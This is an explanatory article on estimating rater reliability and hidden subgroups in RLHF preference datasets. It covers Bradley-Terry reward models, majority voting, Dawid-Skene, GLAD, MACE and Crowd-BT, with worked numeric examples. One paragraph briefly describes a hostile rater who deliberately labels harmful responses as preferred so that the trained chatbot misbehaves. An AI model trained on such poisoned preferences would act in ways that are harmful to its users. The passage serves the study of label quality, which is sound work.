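# Modeling annotator reliability and hidden subgroups in preference datasets

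## What does a preference dataset record, and why do raters disagree?

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about text that AI models wrote. A typical entry holds a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the one a rater preferred. Companies train chatbots on these judgments because people can often pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write a good one themselves. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, often disagree.

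Statisticians can model that disagreement by estimating each rater's reliability from the judgments alone, since there is no answer key, or by looking for hidden groups of raters with different preferences. It matters a lot whether someone who keeps voting against the majority is a bad rater, as the first approach would suggest, or a member of a minority group, as the second would.

### From a choice to a training signal

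*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, this judgment becomes a row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

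Preference datasets usually leave out much of what raters reported. When the AI company Anthropic built HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of this kind, its workers could mark how strongly they preferred a response. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the team discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a fairly mild preference was recorded the same way as an emphatic one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes keeping only which response was chosen and which was rejected as nearly universal practice.

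The next step is to train a reward model, which gives any response a single numerical score. Engineers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with a layer that outputs one number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

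If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and comparisons alone can't show whether either response was good.

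The reward model then replaces the raters. The chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Anthropic trained this way on 137,000 prompts from its dataset and another 369,000 written by a language model, with no person scoring the responses. Any mistake the reward model has learned about what people want therefore affects responses well beyond the comparisons that caused it.

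Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected responses. DPO scores each response by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the original model, then applies the same logistic function to the difference between the two scores.

### What pooling throws away

The Bradley-Terry formula includes a prompt and two responses but no term for the rater. The standard choice is a pooled model, which fits one set of scores to everybody's comparisons and so treats all the raters as a single person who is sometimes inconsistent.

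When several people judge the same pair, teams commonly take a majority vote before training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a pair with a 3-to-2 split then gets the same label, and the same weight in training, as a pair on which all five raters agreed.

Keeping every vote as a separate row fixes part of this. Taken alone, a 3-to-2 pair then fits best at a probability of 60%, or a score gap of about 0.4 points, while a 5-to-0 pair pushes the scores as far apart as training allows. But the 60% still has two possible explanations. All five raters might have been close to indifferent, so that a different three would have formed the majority in a second round. Or three might firmly prefer one response and two the other, and all five would vote the same way every time. Without the raters' identities, the two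 cases produce the same data.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from inattention. Anthropic's workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, although they could have checked a link by clicking it. The company had not expected them to do much fact-checking, so the design of the job was partly responsible.

A rater who tries hard but lacks the necessary skill can give the same wrong label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. The prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. A rater who has never studied the subject may well find that answer convincing. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's team removed prompts with computer code because their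 raters could not judge them.

A hostile worker who wants the finished chatbot to misbehave might click the more harmful response every time. Anthropic told workers to do this in the "harmlessness" half of HH-RLHF, to collect examples of bad behavior. An honest worker following those instructions would produce the same clicks as the hostile one, so you can't tell sabotage from honest work without knowing the instructions.

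Raters can also differ in their values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, and neither group would be making an error. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report a similar case from real data in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, where seven religious and seven irreligious participants happened to write near-identical prompts asking whether God exists. In clusters of prompts like this one, people's preferences differed even though the topic was the same.

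People who share the same values may still interpret "helpful" differently. In the MultiPref dataset, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one wrote 356 words of considerations while the other wrote 53. Raters decide for themselves whether a thorough answer or a quick one is more helpful. Anthropic, for example, deliberately let its workers define helpfulness by intuition.

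Finally, a rater may have no settled preference at all. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped some of the choices afterwards. The participants failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. Some people who reported nothing odd still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some trace of it, which weakens the evidence. But if someone accepts a swapped choice without complaint, their original preference was probably not strong. Lambert adds that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on how the question is framed.

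In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by apparent cause, allowing several causes per pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater error.

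That conclusion is plausible, but the method doesn't fully support it. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters. If one response is long and the other short, a split vote may come from a bored rater clicking at random, but the pair will still be recorded as a disagreement about length. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same new examples, they agreed only moderately. The study does show that contested pairs usually offer something reasonable to disagree about.

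### What the public datasets keep

Votes alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. It also helps to know who cast each vote, to have several raters judge the same comparison (overlap), and to have the same rater judge the same comparison again later (repeats). Public datasets vary widely on the first two. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each comparison in MultiPref has two judgments from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

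| Dataset | Size | Raters | Rater IDs | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | No | None | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 scored responses | 1,500 | Yes, with survey profiles | None planned | Kirk and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two scored responses each | About 1,000 | No | At least 3 raters per response | Wang and colleagues |
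| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | 227 | Yes | 4 raters per comparison | *ResponseRank* |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | Yes | 2,582 prompts with 10 or more raters | Zhang and colleagues |

HH-RLHF is the least useful of these datasets for studying raters because each prompt has one anonymous judgment. Early in the project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

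PRISM has the most detailed information about its participants. Each score has a pseudonymous ID that links to the participant's background and stated values. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them rate responses to the same prompt only by chance, and even then they may see different responses.

HelpSteer2, by contrast, has scores from several people for every response, but the public data do not identify them. Nvidia at first published only the merged scores, and the individual ones came out later with *Diverging Preferences*. To estimate rater reliability without knowing who the raters were, Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of scores as one rater, which gave them six "raters" in place of about 1,000 people. They argue that the six positions differ systematically, which may be so, but a reliability score for a position averages over everyone who filled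 it, so it does not measure any one person's reliability.

MultiPref and Meta's Community Alignment both record rater identities and have several people rate the same prompt. The average MultiPref rater made about 184 judgments, although some made very few. In Community Alignment, the median rater made 67 comparisons, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Having ten or more people rate one prompt, as Community Alignment does, is certainly a new scale, but MultiPref already had four raters per prompt, which Meta's team overlooks in calling its dataset the first with several.

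None of the five came with planned repeats. This is a serious gap because only a second look at the same pair could show whether a rater who went against the majority once would do so again.

### How often raters agree

In 2022, Anthropic researchers compared their judgments with those of their crowdworkers on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed roughly 63% of the time, against the 50% expected from random choices.

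More recent papers mostly use a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements as much worse than small ones. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people directly compare each pair of HelpSteer2 responses, on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". Kappa was 0.489 for the raw data and 0.878 for the published data.

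Agreement rose to 0.878 because the team filtered the data, not because raters changed their judgments. The team kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still lay far apart, and then dropped another 22% where disagreeing judgments averaged out to zero. This is a sensible way to build a clean training set, but 0.878 is nearly meaningless as a measure of how far people agree, because the team calculated it after filtering out the disagreement.

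Similarly, kappa for helpfulness in the original HelpSteer2 scores rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because Nvidia clarified its guidelines and partly because about half of all annotations were excluded from the dataset. The vendor's checks included removing the work of raters who "consistently had low agreement with others", a description that fits careful raters with unusual tastes as well as careless ones. The team did acknowledge, when setting its cutoff for discarding responses, that some differences come from subjectivity rather than misunderstanding.

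With the discarded HelpSteer2 judgments put back, agreement looks much lower. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues counted the comparisons where raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out those where nobody felt more than slightly about it. They found such splits in 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref, with kappas of 0.389 and 0.268. In 15% and 11% of all comparisons, respectively, at least one rater strongly preferred each response. (The HelpSteer2 figure here comes from subtracting one helpfulness score from another, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.489 for head-to-head choices.)

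Even these figures depend on which responses the raters had to choose from. Meta's team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries using responses written to express contrasting values, and found wide variation within every country. Responses sampled from a language model in the ordinary way differ much less in the values they express. A set of four included one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. So raters can agree on most pairs in a dataset simply because the responses don't differ on the values the raters disagree about.

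### Estimating what nobody wrote down

A rater's skill, a rater's group and the "true" better response all affect the data, but the dataset doesn't record them. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables. To estimate them, one writes down a model of how they would produce the votes, then finds the model settings that make the actual votes most probable. The probability of the actual votes under given settings is called the likelihood.

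It would be easy to work out what each group likes from its members' ratings, or to assign raters to groups from what each group likes, but we know neither the memberships nor the preferences. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at one, uses it to estimate the other, and then alternates between the two.

Suppose five raters each judge ten pairs of responses, one long and one short, and choose the long response 9, 8, 7, 2 and 1 times. We assume two groups of equal size and start with a poor guess, that one group picks the long response 60% of the time and the other 40%. Under this guess, the rater with nine long choices has a 96% probability of belonging to the first group, and the rater with seven has an 84% probability. We then re-estimate each group's rate of choosing the long response, weighting every rater by these probabilities. The rates move to 78% and 23%.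 After a few more rounds they settle near 80% and 15%, with three raters in the first group and two in the second. Huang and colleagues use the same alternating procedure, but their latent variable is which response is better in each comparison.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a poor answer. If both groups in this example start at 50%, they fit every rater equally well, so the algorithm can't separate the raters. Both rates move to 54%, the average over all five raters, and stay there, although no rater chose the long response close to 54% of the time.

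## How can a rater's competence be estimated without an answer key?

People who usually know the right answer to a yes/no question tend to agree with each other, while someone who guesses agrees with everybody about half the time. Agreement rates therefore reflect accuracy, and with three raters they are enough to work out how accurate each one is without knowing any of the answers.

### Three accuracies from three agreement rates

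Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer the same long list of yes/no questions, with each yes recorded as +1 and each no as −1. Assume that each rater has a fixed chance p of being right, whether the true answer is yes or no, and that their errors are independent, so Ben is no more likely to get a question wrong when Ana does.

Each label then equals the true answer multiplied by +1 if the rater is right and by −1 if the rater is wrong. When we multiply Ana's label by Ben's, the true answer appears twice and cancels out, because (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1. Only the rights and wrongs remain, and the average product over many questions is

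average(Ana × Ben) = (2p_Ana − 1)(2p_Ben − 1)

If a rater is right with probability p, then 2p − 1 measures how much better than chance the rater does. It is 0 for someone who guesses, 1 for someone who is always right, and negative for someone who is usually wrong.

Say Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions. Their product is +1 in those cases and −1 in the other 26%, so it averages 0.48. Ana and Cleo agree on 66%, which gives 0.32, and Ben and Cleo agree on 62%, which gives 0.24. To get the square of Ana's edge, multiply the two averages that involve her and divide by the one that doesn't:

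(0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

Ana's edge is therefore 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. Ben's edge is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time.

Two raters would not be enough. If Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, she might be 90% accurate and he 80%, both might be about 85% accurate, or Ana might be perfect and Ben right 74% of the time. How often each of them answers yes could help if one true answer is more common than the other, but only if each rater is equally accurate on questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no. If those accuracies can differ, there are five unknowns (two accuracies for each rater, plus the share of questions whose true answer is yes), but the data contain only three independent numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

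*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a project with two raters, both AI classifiers. The researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates of the classifiers' error rates. The classifiers' agreement alone could not have determined those rates, so the final estimates must have depended heavily on the human labels and the built-in assumption that both classifiers were fairly accurate.

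Even with three raters, agreement rates can't distinguish good raters from raters who usually give the wrong answer. If Ana, Ben and Cleo were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, their edges would be −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, but the products would still be 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. More data of this kind would not help, so one has to assume that raters are better than chance on the whole.

The assumption doesn't have to hold for every rater. If Cleo alone were right 30% of the time, she would agree with Ana on 34% of questions and with Ben on 38%, and the calculation would correctly give her a negative edge. But if most of the raters were wrong most of the time, it would make the few good ones look bad.

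Small samples also make these estimates unreliable. With 100 shared questions, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about five points. If Ben and Cleo happened to agree on 57% instead, the same arithmetic would put Ana's accuracy at 102%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, turn the calculation into an algorithm for any number of raters. For each rater, it uses the two others whose agreement with each other is farthest from chance, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero. If the average estimated accuracy is below chance, the algorithm flips every rater's estimate to the opposite side of chance. The number of items their guarantee requires rises steeply as the third most informative rater gets closer to chance. Halving that rater's distance from chance multiplies the number by 64, so two experts and many guessers are little better than two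 raters alone.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A single accuracy per rater is often too crude. A cautious doctor might almost never call a healthy patient sick but miss a third of the sick ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true condition may be unavailable. Their model allows any number of possible answers and gives each rater a separate rate for each kind of error.

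The model has two sets of unknown numbers. The class frequency π(k) is the share of items whose true answer is k. Each rater i has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry θ_i(k, l) is the chance that the rater reports l when the truth is k. A perfect rater has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) shows two such tables from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what phrases in a text refer to. One good player correctly labeled 96% of the phrases that introduced something new, but also gave the label "new" to 21% of the phrases that described a property. A self-confessed spammer chose "new" at least 92% of the time, whatever the correct label was.

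The EM algorithm fits the model by alternating between the true answers and the raters' error rates. In the E-step, it takes the current error rates as given and computes how probable each answer is for each item j:

P(truth of j is k) ∝ π(k) × product over raters i who judged j of θ_i(k, the label i gave)

The symbol ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every possible answer and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the M-step, the algorithm takes those probabilities as given and updates the frequencies and error rates:

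π(k) = average over all items j of P(truth of j is k)

θ_i(k, l) = [sum of P(truth of j is k) over items i labeled l] / [sum of P(truth of j is k) over all items i labeled]

The last formula is an ordinary error count, except that it uses fractions. An item with a 49% chance of being a yes counts as 0.49 of a yes and 0.51 of a no in the table of every rater who judged it.

If Ana answers "yes" to a question, Ben and Cleo answer "no", and half of all true answers are "yes", the product is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for "no". The probability of "no" is therefore 51%, so Ana nearly outweighs the other two. If 60% of all true answers were "yes", then "yes" would be more likely, with a probability of 59%.

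A fitted Dawid-Skene model is in effect a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. For a yes/no question with symmetric errors, each vote has weight log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's probability of being right. The weights are about 2.2 for Ana, 1.4 for Ben and 0.8 for Cleo. A guesser's vote has weight zero, and the vote of someone who is right 10% of the time has weight −2.2, which makes it strong evidence for the opposite answer. The spammer who always says "new" also has almost no effect, because their label is about equally probable under every true answer and so multiplies each product by about the same amount.

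EM can get stuck at a local optimum if it starts from poor estimates, although Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure way" of finding the best-fitting ones. A local optimum fits the data better than nearby estimates, but not necessarily better than all others. The usual remedy is to start from the majority vote, which also assumes that most raters are better than chance.

With more than two possible answers, the flipping problem becomes what statisticians call label switching, where the class names can be rearranged in any order without changing the likelihood. Paun and colleagues tested methods that need no answer key, but they used about five known answers per class to work out which class was which.

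Methods commonly use a few known answers. For an audio-visual dataset, *VGGSounder* (2025) combines votes with a Dawid-Skene model. The model keeps the known labels of a trusted subset fixed and uses each rater's performance on that subset to set their starting confusion matrix. Instead of known answers, *BayesPath* (2026) uses a separate initial estimate for each pathology slide, which replaces the class frequencies. Its only rater is an AI system that looks at several views of each slide. EM then recovered the system's main misreadings, such as heart tissue read as muscle, without labels. The method counts all views of a slide as a single vote, which is sensible because one system's errors on the same slide are unlikely to be independent.

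### Hard items, guessers and raters with few labels

The basic model treats all questions with the same true answer as equally hard. If they aren't, the accuracy estimates are too high. Suppose half the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and on the other half each rater is right 60% of the time. Each rater's accuracy is 80%, and if their errors were independent, two raters would agree on 68% of questions. They actually agree on 76%, because their errors all fall on the hard half. The three-rater calculation therefore gives an accuracy of 86%.

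Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, address this with a model called GLAD, which gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β:

P(rater i is right about item j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i β_j))

In GLAD, a rater with ability 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 2 and 55% of the time on one with easiness 0.2. A rater with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true answer. Easiness is always positive, so a very hard item moves every rater's accuracy towards 50% but never across it. GLAD therefore cannot represent an item that most good raters get wrong, such as one where a fluent response contains a subtle error.

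Whitehill and colleagues tested the idea on simulated images, half of them hard. GLAD mislabeled 4.5%, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and a majority vote 11.2%. (They describe 25 good raters for every bad one, but a majority of such a crowd would almost never be wrong. The reverse ratio gives an error rate close to the one they report.)

GLAD also reached almost the same accuracy from 50 random starting points. This offers limited reassurance because every run started with positive abilities for all raters, so none began near the flipped solution. GLAD's standard settings also favor positive abilities, giving each rater an 84% probability of being better than chance before any labels are used.

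Confusion matrices have a different drawback, which is their size. With K possible answers, each matrix contains K(K − 1) free numbers, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. A yes/no question requires two, but a five-point scale requires 20, and many raters don't give enough labels to estimate 20 numbers accurately. In the simulations of *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012), Dawid-Skene recovered the exact class frequencies when data were plentiful, but its performance deteriorated quickly when data were scarce.

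Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, cut the number of unknowns by assuming that a rater either knows the answer or guesses. With probability θ, the rater reports the truth. Otherwise the rater picks a label from a personal guessing habit ξ that has nothing to do with the item:

P(rater reports l when the truth is k) = θ × (1 if l = k, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξ(l)

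Someone who knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise flips a coin is right 80% of the time. For a five-point scale, MACE needs five numbers per rater instead of 20. But it can't represent honest but systematic confusions, like the Phrase Detectives player's mix-up of properties and new things. For yes/no questions, it also rules out raters who reverse their answers, because in the model a rater's accuracies on yes and on no always add up to at least 100%.

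Paun and colleagues also tried a hierarchical model, which keeps the full confusion matrices but estimates them together. It treats each rater as a draw from a population, learns the population's average and spread from the data, and pulls the estimates for raters with few labels towards that average. In a simplified version, suppose the population counts for as much as ten labels, eight of them correct. A rater with four correct labels out of four then gets an estimate of 12/14, or 86%, while one with 200 out of 200 gets 99%. This suits crowdsourced data such as Phrase Detectives, where half the players gave 13 labels or fewer and one gave 3,395.

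The remaining weakness is EM's starting point. For the full model, Zhang and colleagues divide the raters at random into three groups and average the labels within each group. From how often the groups' labels occur together, in pairs and in threes, their spectral method solves for the groups' average confusion matrices and then for each rater's own. This extends the method used for Ana, Ben and Cleo from individual people to groups and from single numbers to matrices. Given enough raters and items, even one round of EM from these estimates provably labels every item correctly with high probability, and the error in the confusion matrices shrinks about as fast as it can for any method.

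The guarantee is loose in practice. For 100 raters who all answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, the simpler version, which gives each rater a single accuracy, puts every estimated accuracy within about 34 percentage points of the true one, with 95% probability. With 10,000 questions, the margin is still 11 points. Typical errors should be far smaller, but the theorem mostly shows that the estimates converge to the true accuracies as the number of questions grows. A company can't use it to decide how far to trust a particular rater's score.

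### How much better than a majority vote?

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the model produces the same labels as a majority vote, because Ana's weight is slightly less than Ben's and Cleo's combined when yes and no are equally common. The model also provides a confidence for each answer and an accuracy for each rater. If Ana were 95% accurate, her weight would rise to 2.9 and she would overrule the other two.

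Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five real datasets with known answers. The table gives the percentage of items each method mislabeled.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene, majority start | Dawid-Skene, spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (type of bird) | 108 | 39 | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 800 | 164 | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
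| TREC (document quality) | 19,033 | 762 | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Dog (breed) | 807 | 52 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Web (relevance of search results) | 2,665 | 177 | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

Dawid-Skene performed best on all five, by about 3 to 13 points. Spectral initialization made little difference, so starting from a majority vote seems good enough in practice.

Each picture in the bird data had 39 raters, yet a majority vote got 26 of the 108 pictures wrong. If each rater had been right 70% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on fewer than 1% of pictures. So either most raters were barely better than chance (at 55% accuracy, the majority would be wrong on about 26% of pictures) or many of them made the same mistakes. Confusion matrices can help in both cases, by giving more weight to the better raters and by correcting a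 shared tendency to overuse one label. Dawid-Skene cut the number of errors to 12.

Gains were smaller on other benchmarks. Sheshadri and Lease (2013), in *SQUARE*, averaged accuracy over seven yes/no datasets and got 82.2% for Dawid-Skene, 79.2% for majority vote and 78.7% for GLAD. GLAD models item difficulty, but this didn't raise its average accuracy above that of majority vote. It was the best method only on pictures of smiles that its inventors had collected.

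Majority vote does as well as methods that estimate competence when nearly all raters are right. Paun and colleagues found that every method, including majority vote, reached 99% accuracy on a word-meaning task and 94% on an event-ordering task. Majority vote can also do as well when there is little data. No method improved on it for one of Sheshadri and Lease's datasets, which had 150 raters but only 100 items.

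To test the effect of rater quality, Sheshadri and Lease kept the record of who had judged which item in each dataset but replaced the labels with simulated ones. With an average rater accuracy of 95%, majority vote got 97.8% of items right and Dawid-Skene got 99.9%. At 75% accuracy, they got 82.4% and 91.2%, and at 65%, 67.2% and 85.3%. At 55%, both fell to about 45%, worse than guessing. A version of Dawid-Skene that started from the expectation that raters are right about 70% of the time got 56.9%, which suggests that assuming raters are better than chance becomes critical when their accuracy is close to chance. The simulations favor the models because the simulated errors are independent, and Sheshadri and Lease warn that the gaps between methods are much wider than on the original labels.

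*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that confusion matrices work well with three or fewer labels per item. This is consistent with the finding that Dawid-Skene breaks down when data are scarce, if scarce means few labels per rater rather than few per item. When only three people judge an item, it matters a great deal which of them are reliable, but the model can estimate that only if each of them has judged many other items.

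The hierarchical model's results are mixed for a related reason. It reached 93% on the RTE data, against 92% for plain Dawid-Skene and 90% for majority vote. On Phrase Detectives it reached 89%, against 94% for Dawid-Skene and 88% for majority vote. Paun and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the mix of players. A few skilled players did most of the annotation alongside many weak ones, and the model pulled both groups towards a single average. This kind of averaging is a risk whenever raters may fall into distinct groups.

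These models can score the raters as well as improve the labels. Hovy and colleagues compared each rater's estimated trustworthiness with the share of items that person got right. The correlation was 0.90 or higher on all three of their datasets when the model included a mild expectation that people either try or don't. A rater's average agreement with the others correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.73 to 0.81.

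Models such as Dawid-Skene estimate competence better than average agreement does, but the size of the improvement depends on the dataset. Paun and colleagues scored each rater by how often they matched the majority's label. On the order-of-events data, this simple score had a correlation of 0.91 with true accuracy, against 0.92 for Dawid-Skene. The models clearly helped on the harder data, raising the correlation from 0.78 to 0.89 on RTE and from 0.77 to 0.88 on Phrase Detectives.

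The estimates also show which labels are doubtful. When Hovy and colleagues dropped the 10% of items whose MACE labels were least certain, accuracy on the remaining items rose from 93% to 95% for RTE and from 94% to 97% for event ordering.

These four benchmarks are not fully independent, because they all include the RTE labels and several other datasets appear in more than one. Still, their results are consistent enough to act on. Dawid-Skene rarely does worse than a majority vote, and it can do much better when raters differ in skill or share a bias towards one label.

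### What the models take for granted

All these models assume that every item has one true answer. That is reasonable when raters identify dog breeds, but when they compare two chatbot responses, the "truth" is whichever hidden answer best explains the pattern of agreement. Someone with unusual tastes then gets a low accuracy estimate, just as a careless rater does.

The models also assume conditional independence, meaning that one rater's label gives no further information about another's once the true answer is known. Raters who copy each other break this assumption and look more accurate than they are. Honest raters can break it too, if several of them lack the training to spot the error in a persuasive response and so make the same mistake. GLAD loosens the assumption by letting some items be harder for everyone, but errors must still be independent given an item's difficulty.

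*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists a further condition for Dawid-Skene, that raters behave the same way throughout and that the true answer is the only thing about an item that affects how they label it. If a rater tires after an hour, or knows history but not chemistry, the model still fits a single confusion matrix, which averages over their better and worse performance.

Finally, raters' judgments must overlap enough for the model to compare each person with others whose accuracy it can also estimate, though raters don't all need to judge the same items. This rules out HH-RLHF, which has no overlap. MultiPref has much more, but an average pair of its raters shares only two or three comparisons, too few to repeat the calculation for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Dawid-Skene instead compares each rater with the combined estimate from everyone else, so it can use all of that person's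 roughly 184 judgments. Even with a perfect answer key, 184 judgments would measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about three points, and without a key the uncertainty is larger.

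## How are these models applied to comparisons between AI responses?

Dawid-Skene gives each comparison its own hidden answer, so a comparison that only one person judged provides no evidence about that person's reliability. The Bradley-Terry model can avoid this problem because it gives each response a score, and the same score can be used in many comparisons.

### Shared scores in place of overlap

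Suppose Ana compares responses A and C, and nobody else judges that pair. If other raters have mostly preferred A to B and B to C, their choices put A's score above C's. We can then check Ana's choice against those scores.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this idea into a model called Crowd-BT. Each rater has a probability η (eta) of reporting the choice that the Bradley-Terry model would produce, and otherwise reports the reverse:

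P(rater prefers A to B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

Here σ is the logistic function that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. With η = 1, the model reduces to that formula. With η = 0.5, the result is 50% whatever the scores are, so the rater's labels don't affect the score estimates. With η = 0, the rater reverses every choice, and those labels are as useful as a perfect rater's once the model has flipped them. To fit the model, Chen and colleagues first estimate the scores by assuming that every rater is perfect. They then hold the scores fixed while estimating each η, and keep alternating between estimating the scores and estimating η.

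One simulation used 100 objects, 100 raters and 4,000 judgments, and varied how many people judged each pair. When 4,000 pairs were judged once each, Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of all pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for plain Bradley-Terry, and its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values. When 200 pairs were judged 20 times each, the correlation rose only to 0.97, and only 79% of all pairs were ordered correctly. So when each object has a single score that applies to all its comparisons, a labeling budget is better spent on new pairs than on repeated judgments of the same ones.

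Estimating scores was easier in the simulation because each object took part in about 80 comparisons. A response in a preference dataset often appears in only one, and always against another response to the same prompt, so no chain of choices connects an answer about necklaces to an answer about the South African president. A reward model connects them by computing every score from the text with the same parameters. If it has learned from other raters' choices that people prefer correct answers, it can predict the likely choice on a pair that only Ana saw. But Ana's estimated reliability then depends on how good those predictions are, and a reward model that has learned to favor worse responses will underestimate the reliability of raters who choose the better ones.

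Chen and colleagues also tried Crowd-BT on real judgments. They asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 answers about 491 documents. At each method's best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, plain Bradley-Terry 68.2%, and Bradley-Terry applied to majority votes 67.0%. The gain is small, probably because most of these raters were good. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect, but the average rater had made only 20 judgments, so a perfect estimate may just reflect how few judgments a rater made.

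### Random reversals or blurred judgment

Many later models give each rater a sharpness β (beta) that multiplies the score difference:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with β between −1 and 1. A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 tends to prefer the worse response. If the better response scores two points higher, these raters choose it 88%, 50% and 12% of the time, respectively.

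The two forms predict mistakes on different pairs. For example, a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.9 and a sharpness rater with β = 0.7 both choose the better response about 80% of the time when it leads by two points. When it leads by six, the Crowd-BT rater is still wrong 10% of the time, but the sharpness rater is wrong only about 1% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits someone who occasionally misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button, while sharpness suits someone who has trouble telling similar responses apart. For very close pairs, the two forms give the same predictions when β = 2η − 1, so telling them apart requires pairs with an obvious winner.

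Unlike Dawid-Skene, both forms account for the difficulty of each comparison. A small score difference makes a comparison hard for everyone, so the model predicts more disagreement there and lowers its estimates of the raters' reliability less when they disagree.

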